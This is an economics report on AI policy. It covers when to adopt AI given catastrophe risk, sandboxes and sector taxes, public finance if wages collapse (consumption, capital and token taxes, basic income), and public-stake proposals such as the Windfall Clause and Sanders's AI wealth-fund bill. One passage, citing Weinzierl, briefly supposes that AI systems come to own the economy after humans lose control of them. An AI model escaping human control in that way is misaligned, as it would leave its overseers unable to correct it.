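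The exact dates deserve little weight. If the new technology started out 35 percent more productive than the old one instead of equal to it, the best adoption rate in year 20 would be 46 percent rather than 3 percent. The formula also fails if the technology grows faster than the discount rate, because the present values become infinite, so it can't be used for permanent growth of 10 percent a year, as in Jones's examples, at a discount rate of 4 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman say there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the right values.

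### Why firms adopt too early, and what regulators can correct

A firm deciding whether to adopt the new technology makes the same calculation but counts only the damage it would suffer itself. A social media company might profit from AI-written disinformation while the rest of the country suffered the harm. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm counts only the square root of the damage to society, so a firm that causes damage of four times output counts only twice output. With growth of 2.6 percent, about 92 percent of sectors would adopt by year 30 under their formula, while the best share is 29 percent.

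Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose that AI-written political advertising would cause damage worth five times its output, with the advertising firm bearing a fifth of the damage, and that AI trading software would cause damage worth twice its output, all borne by the bank using it. The bank would adopt in about year 29, which is also the best time for society. The advertising firm would adopt in about year 18, but society would be best off if the firm waited until about year 43.

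A separate tax for each sector could correct both decisions. Each tax would equal the expected present value of the damage that a firm ignores, so the bank would pay nothing and the advertising firm would pay a large amount. The tax would fall over time if the estimated probability of a disaster fell faster than the technology grew. But a government would need to know the damage in every sector to set these taxes.

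A uniform tax needs less information, but it can't change the order in which firms adopt. A tax high enough to delay the advertising firm until year 43 would delay the bank even longer. A uniform tax works perfectly only if the sectors that harm society most also harm themselves most.

A regulatory sandbox can change the order in which firms adopt the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's version, sectors with low potential damage choose freely, and the others may not use the technology until a set date. The government could let the bank choose and make the advertising firm wait until year 43. With thousands of firms, however, a single date would be too early for some and too late for others, and firms inside the sandbox would still ignore damage to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore recommend combining a sandbox with a uniform tax. Regulators would still need to know roughly which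 uses are most dangerous, as they already do under the European Union's AI Act.

### Learning by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the perceived probability of a disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent over the first 18 years, although nobody is using the technology. They assume for simplicity that learning doesn't require use, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. If people can learn about AI's harms only by using it, they learn nothing about those harms by waiting.

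Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines a case in which the chance to learn is a reason to adopt sooner, because using AI reveals whether it is harmful. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 percent chance that it also causes damage of 30 in every period it is used. Using it once loses 0.5 on average, so a government that expected to learn nothing would never allow it. But if everyone uses it in the first period, the government discovers whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. There is a 65 percent chance that it is harmless and use continues, so the average result over both periods is −0.5 + 0.65 × 10 = 6.

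If the government couldn't withdraw AI, adopting it everywhere would lose 1 on average over the two periods. But suppose the government first allows half of the possible uses, which gives it a 50 percent chance of noticing the harm if there is any, and allows the rest only if it sees none. This gains 1 on average, even though the first half is permanent.

Gans finds that permanence leads an optimistic government to adopt a technology more slowly, and that a pessimistic government may start adopting if it can learn from using the technology. When learning happens only in what he calls the "lab", a pessimistic government gains nothing by starting early.

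In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann distinguished between what people can learn only by going ahead and what they can learn by studying first. An oil company finds out whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental questions were like the second case. AI raises questions of both kinds. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon, but not how students will behave after several years with AI tutors. Nor could they have shown that American firms would hire fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI.

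A limited release is a compromise between waiting and full adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a new system needs testing on a small group of users, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers disagree about the danger. A developer who is sure a product is safe expects to pay no tax and sees no reason to test it, and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. Their example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks.

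Small tests can miss large-scale harms. In one version of Guerreiro and colleagues' model, if a test with a million users is certain to reveal a problem, a test with ten thousand has only a 10 percent chance of revealing it. Some effects, such as a change in how a whole country votes, may not exist until most people use the system. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports starting with a limit on use and changing it only when the regulator's own beliefs about the danger change.

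Individual firms can take small steps too. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, wait, or pay for a small pilot. A firm that waits can still decide later, but it learns nothing about how AI would work in its own offices. A pilot lets it learn this without committing to full deployment.

### What waiting can destroy

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year even while nobody uses it, so a sector that waits loses some output but can later use a technology as good as if everyone had adopted it from the start. In practice, AI companies pay for research partly with money from customers, so slower adoption would probably slow the technology's improvement too.

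Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, many people who died during a delay would otherwise have lived much longer.

In his model, if people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of them die each year. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile for people now alive only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by at least 2.5 percent. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a year of safety research has to bring it down to 18 percent, because 82 is 2.5 percent more than 80. If the risk is only 5 percent, research has to cut it by about half.

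Bostrom recommends launching early when safety research is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. He also recommends it when research is very fast, because most of the danger is soon removed. The longest delays make sense when research moves at a moderate pace. People who also care about future generations should accept longer delays, because those generations have much to lose from extinction.

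A country that waits could also lose its technological lead. Gan uses an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped improving its models. To limit danger without losing its lead, a government would therefore have to make AI safe enough within that time.

In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months, so a developer with a year to spare has 30 months. The final model would start out about 57 times as dangerous as the government allows, and reducing the danger to the allowed level would take at least 17 months even if the developer used all its computers for safety research. The developer can finish within 30 months and meet the government's limit only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

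Gan suggests doing the safety research first. If computing power quadruples each year, a developer who starts a year late can repeat the original schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work or for customers. In the scenario, the plan of this kind that reduces customers' value least starts with seven and a half months of safety research and gives them about 4 percent less value over five years. These numbers come from one group's judgements, not from measurements, but they show that a short delay could achieve a lot if researchers use it well, while a delay without productive research would only help the rival.

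The risk of losing a lead comes mainly from slowing AI development, not from limiting where AI is used. A government could keep AI out of courtrooms or political advertising for ten years while its companies continued to build better models. That would cost the companies some income, but they probably wouldn't lose their lead.

### Risk aversion and the chance of getting trapped

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people are risk-neutral, so a 1 percent chance of losing everything is no worse than losing 1 percent for certain. Risk aversion would usually strengthen the case for caution about large disasters, as it does in Jones's model. But it doesn't always favour delay. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the usual argument for waiting can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

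The model also assumes that a sector's chance of getting trapped doesn't depend on how many others have adopted. Lock-in usually gets worse as more people use a technology, as it did with QWERTY. A single hospital that gives up its AI system can hire doctors who have worked without one, but if every hospital has used AI for twenty years, there may be none left to hire. The companies that sell the technology will also have more money to oppose any change. This is a reason to adopt more slowly than the model implies, at least where the old skills would disappear.

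### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting for more evidence resolves this dilemma only if the evidence arrives before people depend on the technology.

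Nuclear power is an example. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans recounts that heavy-water reactors were initially cheaper to run than light-water reactors and probably safer. But the United States chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and private companies then used the same design for power stations. Light-water reactors improved while the alternatives fell behind, so it was difficult to switch when people began to worry about safety.

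The dilemma isn't always so severe. Governments forced companies to abandon leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants because substitutes existed, although they cost more. Gans suggests funding research on alternative designs before anyone knows whether they will be necessary. He also finds that it can be better to put more money into the leading design, so that its benefits exceed its harms even if the harms turn out to be real. In many of his cases, making companies pay for damage afterwards works better than banning a technology in advance. Such liability is less useful for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns.

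Collingridge advised worrying less about predicting harm and more about keeping technologies easy to change. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, lowering the chance of getting trapped from 50 to 25 percent would raise the best share of sectors using the new technology in year 30 from 29 to 73 percent. Hospitals and power companies could lower that chance by keeping enough staff who can work without AI. They would have to pay those staff every year, but people could start using the technology much sooner.

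## Which taxes and transfers would still work if labour lost most of its value?

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages, and that revenue would shrink if machines replaced workers. A 25 percent tax on labour raises 15 percent of national income when labour's share is 60 percent, but only 2.5 percent when the share is 10 percent.

Higher rates would not close the gap. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

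*l* / (1 + *hl*)

Here *l* is labour's share of income and *h* measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. If *h* is 0.5, the limit on revenue is 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent, and 9.5 percent when it is 10 percent. Reaching that 9.5 percent would take a tax rate of 95 percent. All American taxes now raise about 25 percent of GDP.

Growth could make up for some of the loss. If output grew sixfold, 2.5 percent of it would equal 15 percent of today's output. That might keep existing schools and hospitals open, but it would do little to share the new income.

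### Where the income would go

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies at three stages of automation. In the paper's framework, production always needs both hardware, such as machines, computers and robots, and instructions, which can come from people or AI software. The two are complements, since a robot without instructions does nothing.

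While AI is only a tool, human thought remains scarce and keeps its share of income. When AI can do some essential tasks alone, workers move to the remaining tasks. Those tasks then limit how much the economy can produce, so the pay for them rises. At both stages, Growiec and colleagues expect AI to increase inequality for a time, but they expect inequality to then fall back towards its old level.

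At the last stage, AI can do every essential task, so human work is no longer scarce. Software isn't scarce either, because a company can copy it onto every available computer. Hardware takes longer to build, so its owners end up with nearly all the income. Suppose hardware and software each start with half of income, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If software becomes ten times as abundant relative to hardware, hardware's share rises to 91 percent.

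This prediction assumes that income roughly follows what each input contributes. A company with the only model able to run a factory could charge a high price for it, even though copying it would cost nothing. Software is more likely to lose its share of income if several companies, or makers of open-weight models, offer similar systems.

### Basic income and basic capital

If almost all income goes to the owners of hardware, a policy has to redirect some of that income to have much effect. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour either universal basic capital, which gives everyone income-producing assets, or a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, funded by taxes on capital. Equal payments don't change the dollar gaps between people's incomes, so their effect on inequality depends mostly on who pays for them.

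A basic income also has to grow with the economy. A payment that starts at a quarter of average income and never rises would be worth about 2 percent of average income after 25 years of 10 percent annual growth. Governments could link the payment to capital income by law, but owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a weaker link. Payments from basic capital grow automatically, because dividends rise with profits.

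Basic capital works only if people can't sell it. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who were building up large stakes. Growiec and colleagues want holdings that nobody can transfer or accumulate. Basic capital would then resemble a basic income, since people would receive the dividends but couldn't use the shares to start a business or leave them to their children. Its remaining advantage over a basic income is political, because abolishing basic capital would mean taking property from every citizen.

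Trials of basic income have generally found that people work only slightly less and feel more secure. But no country has adopted a basic income permanently, and participants in a trial live among people who still have jobs. Matthew Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that a large basic income would help a society cope with losing work altogether. He would rather subsidise work, including tasks that pay badly today but give people a sense of purpose. Korinek and Lockwood cite research finding that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as friendships, daily structure or political stability; otherwise, it forces people to do things that nobody needs.

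### A flat tax with an equal payment

Suppose a government takes 40 percent of all income and divides the money equally. Average income stays the same and every gap between two people shrinks by 40 percent, so the Gini coefficient also falls by 40 percent. An automated economy with a Gini of 0.95 would end up at 0.57 if nobody changed their behaviour. Even if one person received all the income before tax, the Gini after the transfer would be no higher than 0.60.

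Ownership would still become more concentrated. In the earlier example, two equally rich families both earn 8 percent on their wealth, but one saves three quarters of its income and the other saves half. The tax lowers their return to 4.8 percent, so their fortunes grow by 3.6 and 2.4 percent a year. If they are so rich that the equal payment hardly matters to them, the family that saves more will be 3.2 times as rich as the other after a century, compared with 6.7 times without the tax.

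Trammell and Patel conclude that a flat tax would slow the concentration of wealth but not stop it. Most people could live well on the payments it funded, but they would depend on a government that a few owners might come to control.

### What governments could tax

Taxes differ in who ends up paying them and in how people avoid them.

| Tax on | Who bears it | How people avoid it | When it works best |
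|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Owners, and workers if investment falls | Investing abroad, saving less | Under full automation, if countries cooperate |
| Consumption | Anyone who spends, including from old wealth | Producing at home, evasion, reinvesting | While labour's share is falling |
| Land | Whoever owns it when the tax arrives | Undervaluing it | At any stage, but it raises little |
| Robots | Owners, then customers and workers | Relabelling or moving machines | Mainly under full automation |
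| Computing power | Owners, then AI users | Moving data centres, more efficient software | Mainly under full automation |
| AI output (tokens) | AI users and companies | Running models privately, misreporting | During the transition |

### Consumption

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes as labour's share declines. A constant tax on everything people buy reaches wages, dividends and inherited wealth, and it doesn't penalise saving. With a 50 percent tax, someone with $150 can buy goods worth $100, so the tax takes a third of her money. If she first invests the money at 10 percent for 30 years, the tax still takes a third of what she has. A tax of one third on her investment income would cut her return to 6.7 percent, leaving her after 30 years with 60 percent less than she would have without the tax. People who expect this save less, so fewer machines get built.

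By one estimate, a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all existing American taxes. Consumption taxes normally take the largest share of income from the poor, who spend nearly all of it, but using the revenue to pay everyone an equal amount reverses this. If the average person buys $40,000 worth of goods, a 50 percent tax funds a payment of $20,000 to each person. Someone who buys $10,000 worth pays $5,000 in tax and comes out $15,000 ahead.

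Growiec and colleagues rank consumption taxes below capital taxes because they fall on everyone's spending rather than on the most concentrated incomes. They disagree with Korinek and Lockwood partly because the two papers measure different things. Growiec and colleagues measure how much each tax redistributes, and deliberately leave out how people would respond to it. Korinek and Lockwood include that response, but they count only consumption as welfare, so they give no weight to the power that comes with ownership. A government worried about living standards therefore has good reason to start with consumption taxes, but these would not be enough for one worried about who controls the economy.

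Consumption taxes also miss whatever people make or do for themselves. A tax on dishwashers encourages washing up by hand, and Carvalho's family would buy very little because its robots cook and grow food on its own land. Korinek and Lockwood suggest higher rates on goods that people use together with untaxed activities, but that would raise little from such a family.

A more serious limit comes when AI systems, or owners who already have everything they want, reinvest nearly all their income. A government would then have to tax the capital itself. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If AI capital grew from $100 to $120 in a year, the tax would collect $4.80 and leave the rest to grow. Under other assumptions about how people value future consumption, the best rate is about 11 percent.

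Weinzierl asks why AI systems that owned the economy would allow people to tax them. If humans had already lost control of AI, no tax rate would help. If humans were still in charge, he thinks taxing capital would be easier than Korinek and Lockwood suggest, because governments already tax dividends and company profits, and voters might not accept the economic system as legitimate without such taxes.

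### Land and unusually high profits

A land tax does little economic damage because land can't be moved abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. The current owner pays the tax through a fall in the land's price. But the tax can't raise more than the land earns, because nobody would want to own land that was taxed more than that. Land and other natural resources earn at most about 5 percent of income, so even a tax that took all of it would raise only a fifth of what American governments collect now. If resources were as unequally owned as everything else, sharing that 5 percent equally would cut a Gini coefficient of 0.95 to about 0.90.

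Trammell and Patel add that it is hard to separate the value of farmland from the value of, say, its irrigation system. Electricity is easier to measure, because utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

Governments can also tax "rents", which are returns above the minimum investors needed to go ahead. If a company would have built a data centre for a 10 percent return and earns 30 percent because it has no rivals, a tax could take most of the extra 20 percentage points without deterring the project. But if two in three such projects earned nothing, the average return would be 10 percent and there would be no rent to tax. Tax officials can see the profits of successful projects much more easily than the risks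 investors took.

### Robots, computing power and tokens

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from data-centre water fees to a tax on robotaxis. Korinek and Lockwood offer a way to sort such proposals by what they tax. Taxes on equipment, such as robots and chips, discourage investment and are mostly suited to a late stage, when AI owns or absorbs most of the economy's wealth. Taxes on services that people buy for themselves, such as robot cleaning or a chatbot subscription, work like a consumption tax and could start earlier.

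A robot tax needs a definition of a robot, and companies would redesign or rename machines to avoid the tax. Computing power is easier to count, but Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that a developer who did the same work with half the computation would pay half the tax, even though the AI would replace just as much human work.

Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. If a customer's tokens cost $1, a 10 percent tax adds 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. AI companies can underreport tokens, especially those a model uses for hidden reasoning, and users can avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts. If that fails, officials would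 charge a standard amount for each type of model, and inspect the model only as a last resort. They admit that reliable ways of counting tokens from outside don't exist yet. A small country would also face pressure from abroad, since the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital services.

Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. But they would exempt AI that businesses use to make other products, to avoid discouraging investment. The tax would therefore apply to a student using a chatbot but not to a bank that replaced its analysts with AI. Their version could raise money but would do little to protect jobs.

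Falling prices would also reduce revenue from a token tax. At Epoch AI's estimated 13-fold fall each year, a 10 percent tax on a task that costs $1,000 today would raise $100 now and about 60 cents in two years, so use would have to grow 13-fold each year to keep revenue steady. Growiec and colleagues similarly expect the tax to become irrelevant as software's share of income vanishes. This may be too pessimistic, because the price of a token also has to cover the cost of the computers that produce it. A tax on the full price would partly be a tax on hardware, the input they expect to become most valuable.

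### A progressive global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel argue that an automated society that wants to limit inequality will need a high tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth. The two families in the example earn 8 percent before tax. An annual wealth tax of about 2.7 percent on the faster-growing fortune alone would slow its growth from 6 to 4 percent, to match the other's. If returns were 100 percent a year, the tax would have to be about 33 percent.

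A progressive tax on consumption would have a similar effect if everyone expected it to last, since people invest to spend eventually. But the rich could put off spending until a government lowered the rate. Until then they would still own the factories, and Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership because it brings power as well as income.

One proposal is to tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a grant to every newborn. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it deters saving less than taxing people while they are alive. Another option is to require the very rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as charitable foundations must.

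### Lower wages, capital flight and slower growth

The person who pays a tax may not be the one who ends up poorer. Albrecht argues that workers would bear much of a capital tax as long as labour still matters. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

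Suppose capital gets a third of income, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, the after-tax return savers require never changes, and there is no depreciation. A 25 percent tax on capital income would eventually reduce wages by 13 percent. Workers would lose 8.9 percent of the original national income, while the tax would raise only 7.2 percent, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue. If capital got half of income, the same tax would reduce wages by 25 percent.

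A global tax would not solve this problem, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it. But Albrecht's result is close to the worst case for workers. In the model by Moll and his colleagues, owners keep supplying some capital at lower returns, so they would bear part of the tax. The adjustment could also take decades. Albrecht's objection is a good reason not to rely on high capital taxes early, but it weakens as wages shrink, because workers have less wage income to lose.

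Capital flight could get worse over the same period. Suppose investors have equal amounts of equipment in two countries, and one raises its tax. If they earn 5 percent a year and put all new investment in the other country, Trammell and Patel estimate that the low-tax country would have twice as much capital after around a decade. With returns of 100 percent, it would take less than a year. Investors would also no longer need to stay near skilled workers, so they might put factories in international waters or in space.

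Other countries can punish a small tax haven today at little cost to themselves because its population limits its economy, but a haven full of automated factories could outgrow them all. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but call this hope "tenuous". Governments can reduce the problem by taxing things that are harder to move. Taxes on consumption are harder to escape because people care more about where they live than where their money is. One proposal for basic capital likewise bases each company's contribution on its sales in the country rather than where it keeps its factories.

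Even if capital couldn't leave the country, a capital tax would slow growth in an economy where machines build more machines. Suppose owners earn 10 percent a year and reinvest everything left after tax, while the government distributes the revenue to people who spend it. A 40 percent tax reduces growth from 10 to 6 percent a year, and a 20 percent tax reduces it to 8 percent. The higher tax pays people twice as much at first, but after about 37 years the lower tax pays more each year. Older people would therefore have reason to vote for a higher rate than their grandchildren would want. With no tax and no other transfer, people without capital would get nothing, however fast the economy grew.

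### Tools that need workers

Some economists would rather keep labour valuable than compensate workers after it loses value. Daron Acemoglu has long argued that companies automate too much, partly because of taxes. In 2020, he, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25 to 34 percent but equipment and software at only about 5 percent. Suppose someone is willing to do a job for $70, but a 30 percent tax raises the cost of hiring her to $100. A machine that costs $90, or $94.50 with tax, is cheaper for the company even though it uses more of society's resources.

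Equal tax rates would remove this bias, and a robot tax could go further. In a 2025 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that when redistribution is costly, governments should steer inventors away from technology that replaces workers and towards technology that makes them more productive. Inventors don't consider how a new machine affects other people's wages. Steering could also protect the political influence that workers get from being able to strike.

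Steering works against raising revenue, because a robot tax that deters companies from buying robots collects nothing. As labour matters less, steering also becomes weaker and, according to Korinek, less desirable. Trammell and Patel think it cannot keep labour essential forever. Once machines can do a job alone, a tool that requires a worker is just a more expensive way to do it, and a country that insisted on such tools would fall behind others. Steering could still give people some extra years of wages, which they could use to buy shares.

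Redistribution among workers also has to keep changing. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) examines a period when people still build AI, so some workers gain from it while others lose. The tax on the winners that would fully compensate the losers depends on how productive AI has become, so the right rate could change within a few years. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka find that taxing AI itself becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider moving to manual jobs, which they think could happen soon.

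### What to introduce first

Korinek and Lockwood would begin with shared ownership and steering technological development, then move to consumption taxes as labour's share falls, and tax AI capital directly only if AI comes to absorb most of what the economy produces. Basic capital and public investment funds act as insurance because they pay most if wage taxes fail. They are also cheapest to set up early, before share prices reflect that outcome. Governments could end tax breaks for data centres and automation at the same time, since these tax breaks affect jobs most while companies can still choose between people and machines.

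Consumption taxes, a basic income and land taxes can all require preparation. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax that they could raise, but the United States has no national one and would have to build a system to collect it. A basic income needs a way to pay every adult, including people without a bank account. Land taxes need separate valuations of land and buildings.

Capital taxes depend on tax authorities knowing who ultimately owns each company and trust, and on the main economies agreeing to tax at similar rates. The ownership records and the agreement need to be in place before full automation, because by then a country that had attracted most of the world's robot factories would have little reason to sign, and owners who controlled a government could keep their holdings secret.

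Governments can pass some rules before people need them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports on an American bill that would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. A government could similarly pass a law that raises consumption taxes and the basic income automatically whenever labour's share of income falls. Faivre and Cen note that in the United States, tax laws can pass Congress with a simple majority, while most other laws may need a larger one. But a simple majority could also repeal them, so a rule passed early would last only as long as voters could still defend it.

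## Should the public own part of the AI industry?

An existing public shareholding is harder to undo than a planned tax, which Congress can repeal before anyone has paid it. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies discussed giving the public a stake in the AI industry. Most meant a public wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public) rather than the individual holdings in economists' models of basic capital.

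### Why an early agreement costs companies less

Suppose ten AI companies have an equal chance of being the one that eventually makes $1 trillion a year in profit, while the other nine make nothing. If they all agree now to give up a fifth of any future profit, the expected loss for each is $20 billion a year. Once one of them has won, the same fifth costs it $200 billion a year, so it has far more reason to resist and more money to do so.

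Shares that a public fund already holds are harder to take away than a new tax is to block, because opponents would have to pass a bill rather than stop one, and voters would lose payments they were used to receiving. Shares can also be valuable long before a tax on profits raises any money, because fast-growing companies often make losses for years.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) had earlier proposed that AI companies pledge profits rather than shares. Companies would sign a binding commitment to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits, before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such sums. The amount would depend on the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

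| Slice of annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Part of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The rates work like income tax bands. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.4 trillion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit. Today gross world product is roughly $120 trillion, so a company with $200 billion in profit would owe about $800 million.

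The pledge is cheap to make because most companies will never earn so much. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that for a company with a 1 percent chance of reaching $5 trillion, the expected cost in 2019 was about $650 million, even if the payments then continued forever. They use the same point to argue that the clause is legal. American company directors must act in the company's interest, but courts give them wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion. The company had been valued at only $100 million earlier that year, and the options were reasonable pay at the time because they might have turned out to be worthless.

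Enforcing the clause would be harder. A company could move profits into a business that had never signed, or use accounting to make its profits look smaller. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting could prevent some of this, but not deliberate refusal to pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* examines what an English court could do after a breach. Courts usually award damages for the other party's loss, and an organisation that was only going to pass the money on to others may have lost very little. *England & Wales & Windfalls* finds that English law differs from the law of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, in several ways that could make the clause harder to enforce in Britain.

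No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's 2019 rule capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps would have gone to its non-profit parent. In its 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares, some of which went to the non-profit. The non-profit now gains from any rise in OpenAI's value, but it gave up its claim to everything above the caps, which would have mattered most if profits became enormous. A company's early promise can therefore be negotiated away later, especially when the people it was meant to benefit take no part in the negotiation.

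O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall than the windfall clause. One advantage of the clause is that it needs the consent of a few companies rather than a political majority. *Democratising AI* (2023) also treats the clause as a middle way, for a future in which taxes fail to capture the profits of a few dominant companies.

### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would require large AI companies to hand over half of their shares as a tax. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

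Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares rather than cash. As the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains in *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Someone who owned ten of the original shares would see their stake fall from 10 percent to 5 percent.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members from lists supplied by leaders in Congress, with the Senate's approval, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would also place as many directors on each company's board as the fund's shares allowed.

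Sanders's office estimates that his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices, and that paying out 5 percent a year would give every American more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A 4 percent payout would give each of about 340 million people roughly $820.

The cash for these payments is less certain than the value of the shares. The bill bars payouts that would force the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Fast-growing technology companies pay small dividends or none. If dividends averaged 1 percent of share value, each person would receive about $200. The commission could press companies to pay more, but they would have to pay private shareholders the same dividend per share. To send the public $350 billion, the companies would have to distribute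 $700 billion, which they could no longer invest.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it would also apply whenever a company issued new shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells shares to raise another $10 billion. It must also give the fund the same number of shares for free. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund's half has grown from $50 billion to $55 billion, so raising the money has cost the private owners $5 billion. Unlike a tax on existing shares, which falls on investments people have already made, a tax on new shares would discourage future investment.

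The sales threshold creates a similar problem. If a young company is worth $4 billion when its AI sales reach $200 million, one more sale costs its owners $2 billion, so they might prefer that the company stop growing. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their schedule to avoid this by letting a company always keep at least half of any extra profit.

The bill had one sponsor and had gone to the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

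### OpenAI, Trump and Amodei

AI companies and the Trump administration have discussed much smaller stakes. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas first published in April, OpenAI calls for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, "including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*).

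President Trump spoke warmly of the idea in June, telling reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In February 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but The Center Square, a news service, reported that none existed by June 2026. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in AI companies.

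In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5 percent of its shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* describes a plan in which every leading American developer would contribute the same percentage to a shared fund. The talks had gone on for more than a year but were still "conceptual", and the plan might need an act of Congress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies", but *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (Smillie, 2026) does not list them.

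| Public stake | Value | Yearly payment per American at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $820 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $82 |
| 5% of OpenAI, at its $852 billion valuation | $43 billion | $5 |

A 5 percent stake would add little to anyone's income unless AI companies became many times more valuable. If their value rose twentyfold, a 5 percent stake in the companies in Sanders's bill would pay each person about $1,650 a year. People would also be most likely to need the money in that case.

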